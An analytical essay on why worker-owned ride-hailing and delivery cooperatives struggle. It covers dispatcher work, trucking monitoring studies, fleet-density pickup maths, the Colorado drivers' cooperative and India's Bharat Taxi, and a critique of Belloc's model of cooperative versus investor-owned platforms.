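Nosh's software assigned orders and planned routes, but dispatchers watched it throughout the shift and often overrode it. In one case, a courier's first meal was getting cold while he or she waited for a second order, which was late because the restaurant had forgotten to start a timer. The courier contacted a dispatcher, who changed the route so that the first meal could be delivered immediately without a penalty. Dispatchers also reassigned distant orders that came in at the end of a courier's shift, dealt with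 refunds and calmed couriers who were angry with slow kitchens. Nosh topped up couriers' earnings to the local minimum wage unless they were gaming the system by rejecting orders. Such a guarantee restores some of the incentive to slack, so someone has to judge who is slacking.

Some of these tasks existed only because the software was poor. Administrators typically had four programs open at once, and one administrator doubted that Nosh's arrangements could ever support a big city. A platform with more money would need fewer dispatchers per order. But kitchens run late and roads close for every platform, and somebody has to deal with these problems.

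On the largest platforms, drivers often do the management work that the software leaves undone. *The Ghost of Middle Management* (Vertesi and Enriquez, 2025) draws on 2019 interviews with forty drivers for Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex, Amazon's parcel delivery app. It argues that companies like these automated only the routine part of a middle manager's job and dropped the rest, which workers now do unpaid. Where a shift manager would once have drawn up a rota, one driver spent four or five hours every morning trying to claim blocks of work as the app released them, and others paid outside services to claim blocks for them. Drivers also trained one another in online groups and helped colleagues reply to termination emails, many of whom had little else resembling an appeals process.

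If Vertesi and Enriquez are right, a conventional platform's management overhead understates what it costs to manage the work. Suppose a wrong address takes a driver 15 minutes to sort out alone, or five minutes with help from a dispatcher, and both people's time is worth $24 an hour. The problem costs $6 in time if the driver works alone and $4 if the dispatcher helps, split equally between the two. A company that doesn't pay drivers for the delay saves $2 by having no dispatcher. The members of a cooperative bear both people's costs, so they save $2 by having one. The cooperative would report higher overhead than the company even though it handled the problem more cheaply.

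Platforms can probably use AI for more of this work now than when these interviews took place. But Nosh's couriers valued being able to reason with a person, and some had left larger platforms partly for that reason. A cooperative may therefore choose to keep some dispatchers even if it could operate without them.

### Who owned the trucks

Software can do a good deal of supervision, but it can do so for investors as well as workers. American trucking provides some evidence on how cheaper monitoring affects ownership, because on-board computers spread through the industry when many drivers owned their trucks.

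*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) explains why a driver might own the truck. Once a truck left its base, the trucking company knew little except whether it arrived on time. A driver could drive fast, take a long break to rest or see friends, and still meet the deadline, but this wore out the truck and wasted fuel. Drivers who owned their trucks paid for the damage themselves, so they had reason to drive steadily.

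Driver ownership also had a drawback. A dispatcher tries to find each truck a load for the return journey, often when the truck has nearly reached its destination. If the company owns the truck, it can order the driver to take that load. The driver can quit, but then has to find another way home. An owner-operator (a driver who owns the truck) can refuse the load and drive off, a right the industry calls "no forced dispatch". This leads to haggling, encourages owner-operators to look for other loads to strengthen their bargaining position, and discourages dispatchers from arranging return loads with tight deadlines.

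A driver should own the truck if the loss from bad driving under company ownership would be greater than the loss from bargaining under driver ownership. Suppose that on a long journey the loss from bad driving is $60 and the loss from bargaining is $40. Driver ownership is then better by $20. Now the company installs a computer that records speed and engine use, so it can reward or insist on steady driving. If the loss from bad driving falls to $20, including the cost of the computer, and the loss from bargaining stays at $40, the company should own the truck.

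The simplest computers, called trip recorders, cost about $500 in 1992 and stored data for the company to read when the truck returned. More expensive systems also sent the truck's location and let drivers and dispatchers exchange messages. Hardly any trucks had either in 1987. By 1992, nearly 35 per cent of company-owned trucks that usually worked 500 miles or more from base had one, compared with about 10 per cent of driver-owned trucks working at that distance.

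Baker and Hubbard used census surveys covering 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. Over those five years, the share that owner-operators drove fell from 14.6 to 10.1 per cent overall, and from 21.1 to 13.9 per cent among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base.

Something else could have caused the decline, so they sorted the trucks into 3,676 narrow groups, such as refrigerated vans based in California that carried food long distances. They checked whether driver ownership fell furthest in the groups that adopted the most computers. Their main estimates come from the 426 groups that had both owner-operators and company drivers in both years. In these groups, an increase in the share of trucks with computers from zero to 20 per cent went with an 8 per cent fall in the share of owner-operators, and a 15 per cent fall on long hauls. On this estimate, computers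 account for slightly more than a quarter of the overall decline.

Companies might still have installed computers where they were already replacing owner-operators for other reasons. To deal with this, Baker and Hubbard used differences in cargo. For example, a company that carries chemicals may want a computer partly to satisfy its insurer, and there is no obvious reason why its cargo would have changed the case for driver ownership between 1987 and 1992. Using this method, they attribute about half of the decline to computers.

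Fuel use suggests that the computers changed how people drove. Company-owned long-haul trucks with trip recorders travelled 0.29 miles further per gallon than those without any computer. For driver-owned ones the gain was only 0.13 miles, presumably because owner-operators were already driving carefully. The difference between the two gains would have saved about $620 a year on a truck covering 100,000 miles, though few owner-operators had trip recorders and the estimate is imprecise.

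Short-haul trucks show the opposite pattern, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to differences between jobs within the same group. With a simpler method that includes all 3,676 groups, the effect is too small to distinguish from zero, although nearly half of those groups had no owner-operators at the start. The direction of the effect on long hauls is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain.

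A study of taxis provides similar evidence. In *Information Technology, Capabilities and Asset Ownership*, Rawley and Simcoe propose that firms will own more of their vehicles when technology replaces drivers' knowledge of the trade. The version published in 2013, *Information Technology, Productivity, and Asset Ownership*, reports that taxi firms increased the proportion of cabs they owned by 12 per cent when they adopted computerised dispatch.

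### From trucks to apps

An owner-operator gets the whole benefit of looking after the truck and can refuse a load without asking anyone. A member of a 1,000-driver cooperative, by contrast, has one vote in a thousand. Membership never gave drivers much reason to drive carefully, so better monitoring can't take that advantage away from cooperatives.

Cheap tracking doesn't always lead companies to buy the vehicles, either. Uber tracks its drivers far more closely than a trip recorder could, yet the drivers own or rent their cars. Uber doesn't need to own the cars to keep control of the app and its rules.

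The trucking argument applies more directly to cooperatives like the plywood mills. They would have lost part of their advantage if software had let managers at conventional mills see as much as the members could. A ride-hailing cooperative probably has no such advantage to lose, so tracking should help it and Uber about equally.

Better monitoring may also give workers a stronger reason to want control. Baker and Hubbard assume that companies and drivers choose whichever arrangement creates more total value, and they don't measure who received the gains. If employers didn't pay company drivers for losing the freedom to hurry and then rest, some of the saving came from making the drivers worse off, as Marglin argued about factory discipline. Members of a cooperative could decide for themselves how closely to track one another and what to do with the records, though having that choice doesn't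 make a cooperative cheaper to run.

Software might also reduce the bargaining costs that counted against driver ownership in trucking. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, a companion paper by Baker and Hubbard, found that better monitoring with the same computers led businesses to carry more goods in their own trucks, while better coordination led them to use outside carriers more. When an owner-operator refuses a load hundreds of miles from base, the company may have no other truck in the area. When a ride-hailing driver declines a trip, the app can offer it to someone else within seconds, so the refusal does little harm as long as another driver is nearby.

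## Matching and dispatch: why fleet size matters more than the algorithm

When a ride-hailing driver declines a trip, the delay depends on how far away the next driver is. That driver may be only a minute further away in a large fleet but across town in a small one. A cooperative with a hundredth of Uber's drivers would therefore have much slower pickups, even if it ran an exact copy of Uber's software.

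### How the software chooses a driver

Dispatch software estimates how long each idle driver would take to reach the passenger. The simplest rule is to send the nearest driver, but this can waste time when two requests arrive within seconds of each other. Suppose Ann asks for a ride when Carla is two minutes away and Dev is three. The software sends Carla. A few seconds later, Ben asks for a ride. Carla was one minute from Ben, but she is already on her way to Ann, so the software sends Dev, who is six minutes away. The two pickups take eight minutes of driving in total. If the software had waited and matched both requests together, it would have sent Dev to Ann and Carla to Ben, which takes four minutes.

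Platforms can therefore match drivers and passengers in batches. *Expected Optimal Distances of Random Bipartite Matching in D-dimensional Spaces* (2024) sets out the trade-off. If the software matches every τ seconds, a passenger waits τ/2 seconds on average to be matched, then waits for the driver to arrive. The platform picks the τ that minimises the average pickup time plus β × τ/2. The weight β should normally be above 1, partly because people are more anxious before they know a car is coming.

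Batching helps a busy platform much more than a quiet one. With 1,200 requests an hour, a ten-second batch contains three or four requests on average. With 12 an hour, requests come about five minutes apart and a ten-second batch hardly ever contains two, so even sophisticated software mostly sends the nearest driver.

### The square-root rule

Let ρ be the density, meaning the number of idle drivers per square mile. Suppose that their positions are random and that the software always sends the nearest one. A circle of radius r around the passenger has an area of πr², so it contains πρr² idle drivers on average. The chance that it contains none is e^(−πρr²), which is also the chance that the nearest driver is more than r away. Adding up this chance over every distance from zero upwards gives the average distance to the nearest driver:

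average distance = ∫₀^∞ e^(−πρr²) dr = 1/(2√ρ) = 0.5/√ρ

With four idle drivers per square mile, the nearest is a quarter of a mile away on average. With one per 25 square miles, a hundredth of that density, the nearest is 2.5 miles away on average. So if a fleet is a hundredth the size of another, its nearest idle driver is ten times as far away on average, as long as both fleets cover the same area and have the same proportion of drivers idle.

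Dividing the distance by the driving speed gives the pickup time. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) finds that the rule is close even with few drivers. With five idle drivers in a round city and the passenger in the middle, the rule overstates the distance by only about 7 per cent. Real streets aren't straight, and drivers gather where they expect passengers, but both affect large and small fleets, so the ratio between the fleets' pickup times should be roughly right.

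*Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* (2021) credits the rule to Arnott (1996), in *Taxi Travel Should Be Subsidized*, whose title refers to a policy conclusion that Arnott and Anas (1993) had already drawn in *Two Notes*. If trips and taxis both double in number, everyone waits less, so each additional trip benefits other passengers who don't pay for it. In an otherwise efficient economy, a subsidy should therefore cover the cost of the taxis' idle time.

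Guillaume Frechette, Alessandro Lizzeri and Tobias Salz reached a related conclusion in a 2019 study of New York's yellow cabs. Dispatch platforms can be more efficient than street hailing, but competition between platforms does harm because it leaves each with a smaller fleet. A new drivers' cooperative adds another platform to that competition.

A better algorithm can make up for only a modest difference in fleet size. If a cooperative's software cut pickup distances by 20 per cent, a rival with ordinary software could match it by having 56 per cent more idle drivers. To match a rival with a hundred times as many drivers, the cooperative would need software that cut distances by 90 per cent.

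Small platforms may also serve the suburbs especially badly. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (2021) models a driver's unpaid time per ride as n/λ + t/n, where n is the number of drivers in an area, λ is the rate at which passengers appear there and t reflects how long it takes to cross the area. The first term is the wait for a request, and the second is the drive to the passenger. (The model puts drivers on a circular road, so pickup times shrink in proportion to n, not its square root.) If a city centre has twice as many drivers and twice as many passengers as a suburb of the same size, drivers wait equally long for a request in both places. But pickups in the centre take half as long, so drivers have a reason to move there. This matters most on a small platform, where pickups are longest.

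### What a longer pickup costs the driver

A driver earns nothing on the way to a passenger, so long pickups reduce her pay as well as annoying the customer. The figures below are hypothetical. They assume that each ride costs $15 and takes 12 minutes, and that the driver waits five minutes for each request. Pay is before fuel and other expenses.

| Platform | Pickup | Commission | Driver's share | Minutes per ride | Pay per hour |
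|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 3 minutes | 25% | $11.25 | 20 | $33.75 |
| Small cooperative | 12 minutes | 20% | $12.00 | 29 | $24.83 |
| Small cooperative | 12 minutes | none | $15.00 | 29 | $31.03 |

Under the square-root rule, pickups take four times as long when density is one-sixteenth as high. The cooperative's drivers earn about $9 an hour less than the company's, even though they keep more of each fare. If they kept the whole fare, they would still earn almost $3 an hour less, and the cooperative would have no money for software or insurance. To match the company's pay while charging a 20 per cent commission, the cooperative would need to cut its average pickup time to about four minutes and 20 seconds. With no commission, it could match that pay with an average pickup time of nearly ten minutes.

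A platform can shorten pickups by keeping more drivers idle, but each driver then waits longer for a request. Suppose a company handles 1,200 rides an hour and its drivers wait five minutes between rides, so that 100 are idle at any moment. A cooperative in the same city with 12 rides an hour could offer equally quick pickups by also keeping 100 drivers idle, but each would wait more than eight hours for a ride. If its drivers waited only five minutes, it would have one idle driver for the whole city. The cooperative's basic problem is therefore a shortage of passengers, which recruiting drivers can't solve on its own.

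### A hundred drivers in Colorado

Drivers Cooperative-Colorado has had this problem in Denver. The Rocky Mountain Employee Ownership Center, a nonprofit that helps set up worker-owned firms, began recruiting drivers at the city's airport in 2022, according to High Country News. Colorado charged ride-hailing companies $111,250 a year for a permit, but the cooperative persuaded the legislature to let it pay $16,000. Drivers buy a $300 share to become owners and keep 80 per cent of each fare. When the service launched in late summer 2024, its fares were generally 5 to 10 per cent lower than Uber's and Lyft's, and they didn't rise when demand was high.

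The cooperative conceded at the time that it couldn't yet compete for rides ordered on the spot, according to Westword's *New Driver-Owned Rideshare App Goes Live, Pays Drivers Higher Wages*. It expected to have 2,500 drivers within a year. Early counts of its drivers vary depending on what they include. CBS News reported that more than 2,000 were joining soon after the launch. Shareable's *Driving change* gives two figures, 620 members and 3,000 drivers "on the ownership track".

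On the first app, notifications failed and the maps were inaccurate, and drivers couldn't get access to the airport. Denver7's *Drivers Cooperative Colorado relaunches with new app and expanded services* reports that the cooperative suspended the service in April 2025 and relaunched it on 16 July. The relaunched service uses software from TADA, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore. TADA owns the technology and the cooperative runs everything else. Passengers pay an extra 60 cents a trip towards the technology, according to Westword's *Driver-Owned Ridershare App Relaunches With Improved Service, Same Benefits for Drivers*.

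The relaunch is a rough test of how much a small fleet gains from better software. Before the suspension, the cooperative provided about 1,500 rides a month. At the relaunch it had just over 1,200 drivers, and its leaders hoped a working app would bring in 8,000 to 10,000. By spring 2026, rides had risen by a third to about 2,000 a month, but the cooperative still had roughly 1,200 drivers, with 90 to 100 online at any given time, according to Denverite's *Drivers Cooperative wants to treat drivers better, but faces one big challenge*. Some of the increase in rides may have come from the cooperative's new access to the airport rather than from better software.

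Two thousand rides a month is about 67 a day. If 95 drivers are online for 12 hours a day, each averages one ride per 17 hours online. That is too little to live on, so most drivers presumably earn their money elsewhere and leave the cooperative's app open in the background.

Ninety-five idle drivers could give passengers decent service in a compact area. If they spread out over 500 square miles, the nearest would be 1.1 miles away on average, or about three and a half minutes at 20 miles an hour. But the cooperative also serves Boulder, Fort Collins, Greeley, Colorado Springs and even Aspen. Over 5,000 square miles, the nearest driver would be 3.6 miles away on average and take 11 minutes. A small platform might therefore do better to cover one part of a city well, even though it would have to turn away passengers elsewhere who want a ride home to the suburbs.

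The cooperative's low commission doesn't protect it from new competitors, either. Throo, a ride-hailing company that charges drivers no commission, opened in Denver in September 2026, three months after launching in New York (Throo, 2026). It will also need to build a fleet from nothing.

### Eight hundred thousand drivers in India

Bharat Taxi, a national ride-hailing cooperative in India, has signed up many drivers but has few rides for them. Amit Shah, the minister of cooperation, told parliament in August 2026 that it had 848,000 registered drivers, 4.4 million registered customers and an average of 11,106 rides a day. That is about one ride a day for every 76 registered drivers and every 400 registered customers. IANS's *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026) reports Shah's figures (a lakh is 100,000).

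Many of those drivers lived in places where the service barely operated. In July, according to IANS's *7.97 lakh 'Sarathis' join govt's Bharat Taxi initiative* (2026), 255,000 were in the Delhi region, 101,000 in Gujarat and about 71,000 in Maharashtra. About 370,000 were elsewhere, and the rest of the country accounted for only 8 per cent of rides in August. The ratio is better, though still very low, where the service is established, at about one daily ride per 46 drivers in Delhi and one per 26 in Gujarat.

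The number of active drivers must be far smaller. In March the government said that Bharat Taxi had created work for nearly 20,000 drivers, according to NewKerala's *Bharat Taxi* (2026). If those 20,000 had shared August's rides, they would have averaged slightly more than one ride each every two days. Density depends on how many drivers are online and idle. The number registered is a poor measure of this, because signing up costs almost nothing and a driver may do it just in case the service becomes popular.

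Drivers' earnings suggest that the business didn't grow much in the meantime. The government put their total income to date at more than Rs 350 million in mid-March and Rs 837 million in mid-August, which works out to about Rs 3.3 million a day between the two dates. Bharat Taxi began operating in December 2025, so even if it started on the first of the month, drivers had averaged at least Rs 3.3 million a day before mid-March too. Over roughly the same period, registrations rose from about 200,000 to 848,000. The two income figures might not measure quite the same thing, but they give no sign that the new registrations brought more rides.

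By mid-November, more than 60,000 drivers had registered in Pune and neighbouring Pimpri-Chinchwad, up from around 35,000, according to *No More Fare Disputes In Pune* (Shukla, 2026). Pune averaged 632 rides a day in August and would have needed nearly 1,100 by November to maintain the same number of rides per registered driver.

Bharat Taxi takes no commission from fares. Shah told parliament in July that drivers pay a separate "nominal" fee to use the platform, although Pune drivers told Shukla that they kept the full fare. An official had earlier said that any charge would probably be less than Rs 10 a ride. Charging no commission may not give Bharat Taxi much of an advantage over Ola and Uber. ThePrint's *Centre-backed Bharat Taxi clocks 4 lakh+ customers* (2026) notes that both moved to subscriptions in India in 2025, and a driver who pays a fixed subscription also keeps the whole fare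 from each additional ride.

### Who controls Bharat Taxi

Eight national bodies, not drivers, set up Bharat Taxi in June 2025, according to Press Information Bureau's *Bharat Taxi* (2026), a government briefing. They include the dairy federation behind the Amul brand, the fertiliser cooperative IFFCO, and the state-owned development bank NABARD. Shah has said the idea came out of discussions about what the government could do for drivers and passengers. He said in a speech that he had concluded legislation alone wouldn't be enough, according to IANS's *'Bharat Taxi' created to stop exploitation of drivers and customers by companies* (2026).

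Drivers have a good claim to the profit on paper. The cooperative puts 20 per cent of its earnings into capital held for drivers and distributes the other 80 per cent to them by kilometres driven. Their control is less clear. A driver becomes a part-owner by buying Rs 500 of shares, not just by registering with the app, and members have reserved seats on the board. The briefing doesn't give the number of seats or describe how members could outvote the founding institutions. The minister answers to parliament for the service, and its expansion depends on government approvals and coordination with the states.

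Bharat Taxi had a minister's support, large institutions behind it and partnerships with Delhi's police and metro, so it is weak evidence about what drivers can build by themselves. Even with that help, it averaged only about 5,600 rides a day in the Delhi region. Most worker-owned platforms will have far less help in finding passengers.

### Borrowing a rival's drivers

Multi-homing, which means working or ordering through several platforms at once, is probably the best way for a cooperative to offset the square-root rule. A driver who waits with two apps open adds to the density of both fleets. Suppose a company has 1,000 idle drivers in a city and a cooperative has ten, so the cooperative's pickups are ten times as long. If 240 of the company's idle drivers also open the cooperative's app, the cooperative has 250 and its pickups are only twice as long.

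In the earlier illustration, the pickup would then take six minutes. At 20 per cent commission a driver would make about $31 an hour, compared with $33.75 at the company. Lowering the commission to about 14 per cent would close the gap. She may also wait less between rides because she has two sources of requests. Isaac Chinyoka, later general manager of the Colorado cooperative, drove for it and for the established companies in the same period, according to High Country News.

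But a driver on an Uber trip can't pick up the cooperative's passenger, so she is least available when the whole city is busy. She may also get two offers at once and take the better one. If the large company pays a bonus for completing several trips in a row, taking a single ride for the cooperative can cost her that bonus. The company also gets the same benefit from drivers the cooperative recruited, so multi-homing narrows the difference in density without reversing it.

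Passengers would have to multi-home too. In Colorado, the cooperative has more drivers online at any moment than it provides rides in a day, so adding a hundred who also drive for Uber would do little for its income. A passenger can compare two apps in a few seconds, but she has to remember to check the smaller one, and she may stop after it quotes her a long wait a couple of times.

### Rides that can wait

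A small fleet has less of a disadvantage when passengers book ahead. If someone books a 6 a.m. airport ride the night before, the software has hours to find a driver, and the passenger doesn't care whether the driver starts one mile away or six. The Colorado cooperative now concentrates on these trips. Its scheduled airport ride costs about $54, compared with about $67 for a similar Lyft ride, according to Hoodline's *Fed-Up Denver Drivers Launch Rebel Ride App To Take On Uber* (2026), which summarises Denverite's reporting. This part of the business may already be competitive on price and punctuality.

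Drivers still have to travel unpaid when passengers book ahead. A Denver driver typically makes about $35 on a trip from downtown to the airport. Suppose the trip takes 35 minutes and she starts 12 minutes away from the passenger. She earns about $45 an hour if she finds another passenger at the airport straight away, but only about $26 if she has to drive back empty. Advance bookings can also help with this, since the software can pair one passenger's morning departure with another's arrival, but only if the cooperative has enough bookings in both directions.

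Contracts bring in passengers without the cooperative having to recruit them one at a time. A transit agency or charity might pay for the same people to travel to the same clinic every week, so a cooperative can plan the routes and assign drivers who live nearby. The Colorado cooperative has provided rides through a nonprofit that helps people who have left prison, and in 2024 it was discussing similar work with refugee groups. In March 2026 it submitted a proposal to Denver's transit agency. But established contractors already have much of this work, and Hoodline reports that the organisers think the cooperative needs either dependable public contracts or many more riders to grow beyond a niche.

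A cooperative that relies on contracts can still count as competitive if it wins them on price and quality, because such contracts aren't subsidies. But it would depend heavily on one or two customers, and its business would be rather different from Uber's.

### One dispatcher for the whole city

A city could also require every platform to send its requests to a shared dispatch system, which would offer each trip to the nearest idle driver, regardless of which app the driver used. A cooperative with ten drivers would then draw on the same pool of drivers and requests as the largest company. Passengers and drivers could choose between platforms on price, pay or ownership, because their choice would no longer affect pickup times.

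The largest company has little reason to agree to this. If it has 1,000 idle drivers and the cooperative has ten, sharing shortens the cooperative's pickups by 90 per cent and the company's by only 0.5 per cent. The company also loses its main advantage. Sharing would therefore probably require a law, and someone would have to run the system and set rules for dividing rides fairly.

Small platforms could pool their drivers voluntarily. If ten cooperatives of equal size in one city did this, their pickups would be about two-thirds shorter. Cooperatives in different cities can't help each other in this way. Groups in Minnesota, Illinois and Virginia have approached the Colorado cooperative about expanding to their states, according to Denver7. They might all save money by using the same software, but they are too far apart to share drivers.

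India has two public-minded platforms that could try it. The government of West Bengal runs a ride-hailing app, Yatri Sathi, and Bharat Taxi signed an agreement to work with it in July 2026. Under the agreement, Bharat Taxi is responsible for enrolling drivers, cooperative membership, drivers' welfare and publicity, but not dispatch.

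## A model of two rival platforms, one worker-owned and one investor-owned

A drivers' cooperative with as many drivers and passengers as its investor-owned rival, and equally good software, could still lose if it had to pay more for start-up capital. Filippo Belloc, an economist at the University of Siena, developed a model of this contest in 2019 and published a revised version in 2024. He fully accepts the case for automation, assuming that organising and monitoring workers through an app costs the same whoever owns the platform.

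### The lowest and highest commission

Customers want c rides a quarter and pay r for each. Building the platform costs I a quarter, and organising and monitoring the drivers costs m. The investor already has the money for the platform, but workers have to borrow it, so their cost of capital is higher by i. The investor-owned company keeps a share α of each fare as its commission, while the cooperative's members divide what is left after costs.

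The company collects αrc in commission and spends I + m. The lowest commission at which it breaks even is therefore:

α = (I + m)/(rc)

A cooperative member earns r − (I(1 + i) + m)/c per ride, and a driver at the company earns (1 − α)r. Setting these equal gives the highest commission the company can charge before its drivers would do better in a cooperative:

α = (I(1 + i) + m)/(rc)

The highest commission exceeds the lowest by Ii/(rc). If i is above zero, the company can choose a commission between the two, pay drivers slightly more than the cooperative could, and still make a profit. Drivers in the model move to whichever platform pays more, so the company gets all of them. The cooperative survives only if i is zero, and then only because Belloc assumes that drivers prefer the cooperative when the pay is equal.

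His main example is a small app with 2,000 rides a quarter at $20 each, so revenue is $40,000 a quarter. He sets I at $15,000 a quarter for a year, drawing on a survey in which the median cost of an app ran from about $25,000 to $115,000, depending on complexity. He sets m at $2,500 and i at 1 per cent.

| Platform | Kept from each fare | Driver's pay per ride | Owner's profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
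| Company, lowest commission | $8.75 (43.75%) | $11.25 | $0 |
| Company, highest commission | $8.825 (44.125%) | $11.175 | $150 |
| Cooperative | $8.825 | $11.175 | none |

The company wins because of a difference of 7.5 cents a ride.

### How little would reverse the result

The company's 7.5-cent lead is less than 0.4 per cent of the fare. The cooperative would win every driver if it spent $2,300 a quarter on monitoring instead of $2,500, or if passengers would pay ten cents more to ride with an owner. But six extra hours of meetings a quarter, at $25 an hour, would double the company's lead.

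The gap also shrinks as the market grows, because the same interest bill is spread over more rides. With 200,000 rides a quarter and unchanged costs, the gap would be less than a tenth of a cent per ride. The company would still get every driver, since drivers in the model switch platforms for even the smallest difference in pay.

Real workers are less sensitive to pay gaps than the drivers in the model. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006), in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, found that Italian cooperatives paid 14 per cent less on average than conventional firms between 1982 and 1994, while the gap in the model is 0.7 per cent of a driver's pay. The cooperatives still kept enough workers to operate, perhaps because they offered steadier employment.

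Belloc's result therefore depends on the two platforms being otherwise identical. Costlier capital then decides which one wins, but almost any other difference between them would matter more. A few extra minutes' drive to each passenger, for example, would cost a driver much more than 7.5 cents.

### Rides counted as members

Belloc also calculates a "survival size", the smallest cooperative that could match the pay at a company charging a given commission. The formula is (I(1 + i) + m)/(αr). If the company charges 20 per cent, it keeps $4 of each $20 fare, so the cooperative must spread its costs of $17,650 over about 4,413 rides to match the company's pay. After running the model with a range of values, he concludes that a typical platform cooperative is unlikely to have fewer than 2,000 members.

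But each worker in the model provides exactly one ride a quarter, so the formula counts rides rather than workers. A driver who gives ten rides a day on 60 days provides 600 a quarter, and eight such drivers would be enough. Belloc finds it encouraging that the predicted sizes are close to the membership of real cooperatives such as Stocksy, which has about 1,000 photographers. That comparison is valid only if each photographer sells one picture a quarter.

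The survival size is also inconsistent with the main example, which has only 2,000 rides. A company charging 20 per cent on those rides would collect $8,000 but have costs of $17,500, so it would fail too.

The model's costs are very low for a platform business. Besides drivers' pay, they include only an inexpensive app and its upkeep. The model leaves out insurance, marketing and licences, some of which grow with the number of rides.

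The model also fixes demand at exactly c customers who will pay r, so neither platform can attract more by advertising or cutting fares. Belloc justifies this by saying that platforms commonly set a minimum fare and let workers compete on price, but Uber itself quotes the fare.

In the appendix version of the model, demand falls as the price rises. Suppose the fare starts at $40 and drops by one cent with each additional ride. The investor-owned platform takes a percentage of revenue, so it maximises revenue by providing 2,000 rides at $20 each. A cooperative that maximises income per member would stop at about 1,330 rides and charge $26.70, because each new member lowers the fare for everyone. Its members might earn more, but it would not be competitive on price.

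### The cost of getting organised

An investor can start a platform by buying an app and advertising for drivers, but workers first have to find each other, agree on a plan and deal with programmers and lenders. Everyone who joins later benefits from this work, so each potential founder would rather leave it to somebody else. Belloc assumes that a cooperative solves this problem by charging each member a fee, p, to cover the founding costs.

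The fee raises the survival size, but the printed formula is wrong because its denominator is p − αr instead of αr − p. With a fee of $20, a 20 per cent commission and a $20 fare, the printed formula gives a survival size of about 1,100. That is smaller than the size without any founding costs, although the accompanying text says it should be larger. The corrected denominator is −$16, so no size is large enough, because members would be paying $20 to avoid a $4 commission.

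The absurd result comes from charging a founding fee to a member who gives only one ride. Spread over 600 rides, a $20 fee costs about three cents a ride. That still matters because the outcome depends on just 7.5 cents. With the fee included, the cooperative would need capital about 0.4 percentage points cheaper than the investor's to match the investor-owned platform.

### Network effects and helpful drivers

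In another extension, customers pay more as the platform becomes more popular. With Belloc's numbers, the revenue from each ride rises from $20 to about $20.77. The cooperative's members get all of the increase, while the company's drivers get only part of it if the commission stays the same. The company therefore has to lower its commission to keep them.

It can afford to, because its revenue has risen as well. The lowest viable commission falls to 42.1 per cent and the highest to 42.5 per cent, and the difference in pay is still 7.5 cents. These figures assume both platforms have the same number of customers, but in practice the larger one would get more of the network effect.

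Cooperation between drivers could help the cooperative more. Suppose drivers can share information that raises one another's earnings. A company driver receives a percentage of her own fares, so she gains nothing by raising other people's. In Belloc's cooperative, the members pool their revenue and share it equally. If one member's help is worth ten cents to every other member, she gets back almost ten cents, and she will help if she values the effort at less than that. The main result would reverse if the members' help added more than 7.5 cents to income per ride, after subtracting the value of their effort.

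Pooling fares gives drivers much financial reason to help each other only if one driver's help reaches everybody. A warning about a blocked street might be worth ten cents each to 20 nearby drivers, or $2 in total. In a cooperative of 2,000 that shares fares equally, the driver who sent it would get a tenth of a cent. Real cooperatives also may not pool their fares. Drivers at the Colorado cooperative keep 80 per cent of their own, so they have little more financial reason to help each other than Uber's drivers do.

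### What changed in 2024

*A simple comparative model of worker-managed and capital-managed digital platforms* (Belloc, 2024) reaches the same conclusion with fewer costs. It includes the cost of monitoring in the platform's price and leaves out repayment of the loan, so the cooperative pays only the extra interest, Ii. The company can then break even with a commission close to zero, and the highest commission it can charge is Ii/(rc). On the 2019 figures, that maximum is about 0.4 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier model. The new model also drops founding costs, survival size and worker buyouts.

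Belloc then draws 10,000 random combinations of values. In most of them the maximum commission is around 25 per cent or below, which he considers consistent with Uber's 20 to 30 per cent. This match is weak evidence for the model because it depends on the ranges he chose, which allow a platform to cost up to $250,000 and the extra cost of capital to reach 50 per cent. With 2,000 rides at $20, a maximum commission of 25 per cent requires extra interest of $10,000 a quarter, for example 20 per cent on $50,000.

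The new version also finds that cooperatives may be more efficient even when they can't survive. This result comes from an inconsistent definition of cost. The company's variable cost per ride is the driver's pay, while the cooperative's is its interest, with members' pay left out. When i is zero, the cooperative therefore appears to provide rides at no variable cost, even though a ride takes the same amount of a driver's time on either platform.

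The investor's profit equals Ii, the extra interest the cooperative would have paid, which raises the question of why he wouldn't lend to the cooperative instead. Belloc suggests that banks could lend more cheaply than a single investor. The investor may also hope to get the market to himself and then raise the commission, since drivers would no longer have a rival platform to join.

### Why a cooperative pays more for money

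*A Political and Economic Case for the Democratic Enterprise* (Bowles and Gintis, 1993) starts from the fact that most workers have little wealth. They can't pay for a firm themselves, and they lack the collateral lenders want.

A lender wants collateral partly because it can't control the risks a borrower takes. Suppose a cooperative with no money of its own borrows $60,000. A cautious plan is certain to bring in $70,000, while a gamble has an even chance of bringing in $110,000 or nothing. Ignoring interest, members keep $10,000 from the cautious plan and an average of $25,000 from the gamble, because the lender bears the loss if it fails. They have reason to gamble even though the cautious plan brings in more on average. If they had put in $40,000 and borrowed only $20,000, the cautious plan would leave them with $50,000 and the gamble with an average of $45,000. A lender who expects borrowers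 with little at stake to gamble will charge them more or turn them down.

An investor who buys enough ordinary shares in a conventional firm can vote to replace its managers. Members of a cooperative keep the votes, so outsiders have to rely on the members' promises. Dow (2025) argues in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me* that members who borrow a large sum to buy equipment will be tempted to run it down, pay themselves the proceeds and default. An employer might similarly be tempted to stop paying wages, but the workers could quit straight away.

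Members could put in more of their own savings, but if the cooperative fails, they lose those savings and their jobs together. An investor can spread the same money over many companies.

Dow describes a model that Bowles and Gintis published in 1994, in which a cooperative balances the higher interest rate that comes with more debt against the greater risk to members who put in more of their own money. Even the best mixture costs more than a wealthy investor's capital, but the cooperative gets more effort from its workers. Cooperatives outcompete investor-owned firms only when workers are wealthy enough that this advantage outweighs the extra cost of capital. In Belloc's main model the advantage in effort is zero, so even a tiny extra cost of capital is decisive.

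Members may also be reluctant to invest their earnings in the business. Jensen and Meckling (1979) made this argument in *Rights and Production Functions*. As Bowles and Gintis summarise it, workers who lose their claim on the firm's assets when they leave will invest too little and pay themselves too much. Suppose new software costs each member $1,000 and brings each of them $300 a year for five years. It is worth buying, but a driver who plans to leave after three years would get back only $900 and would vote against it.

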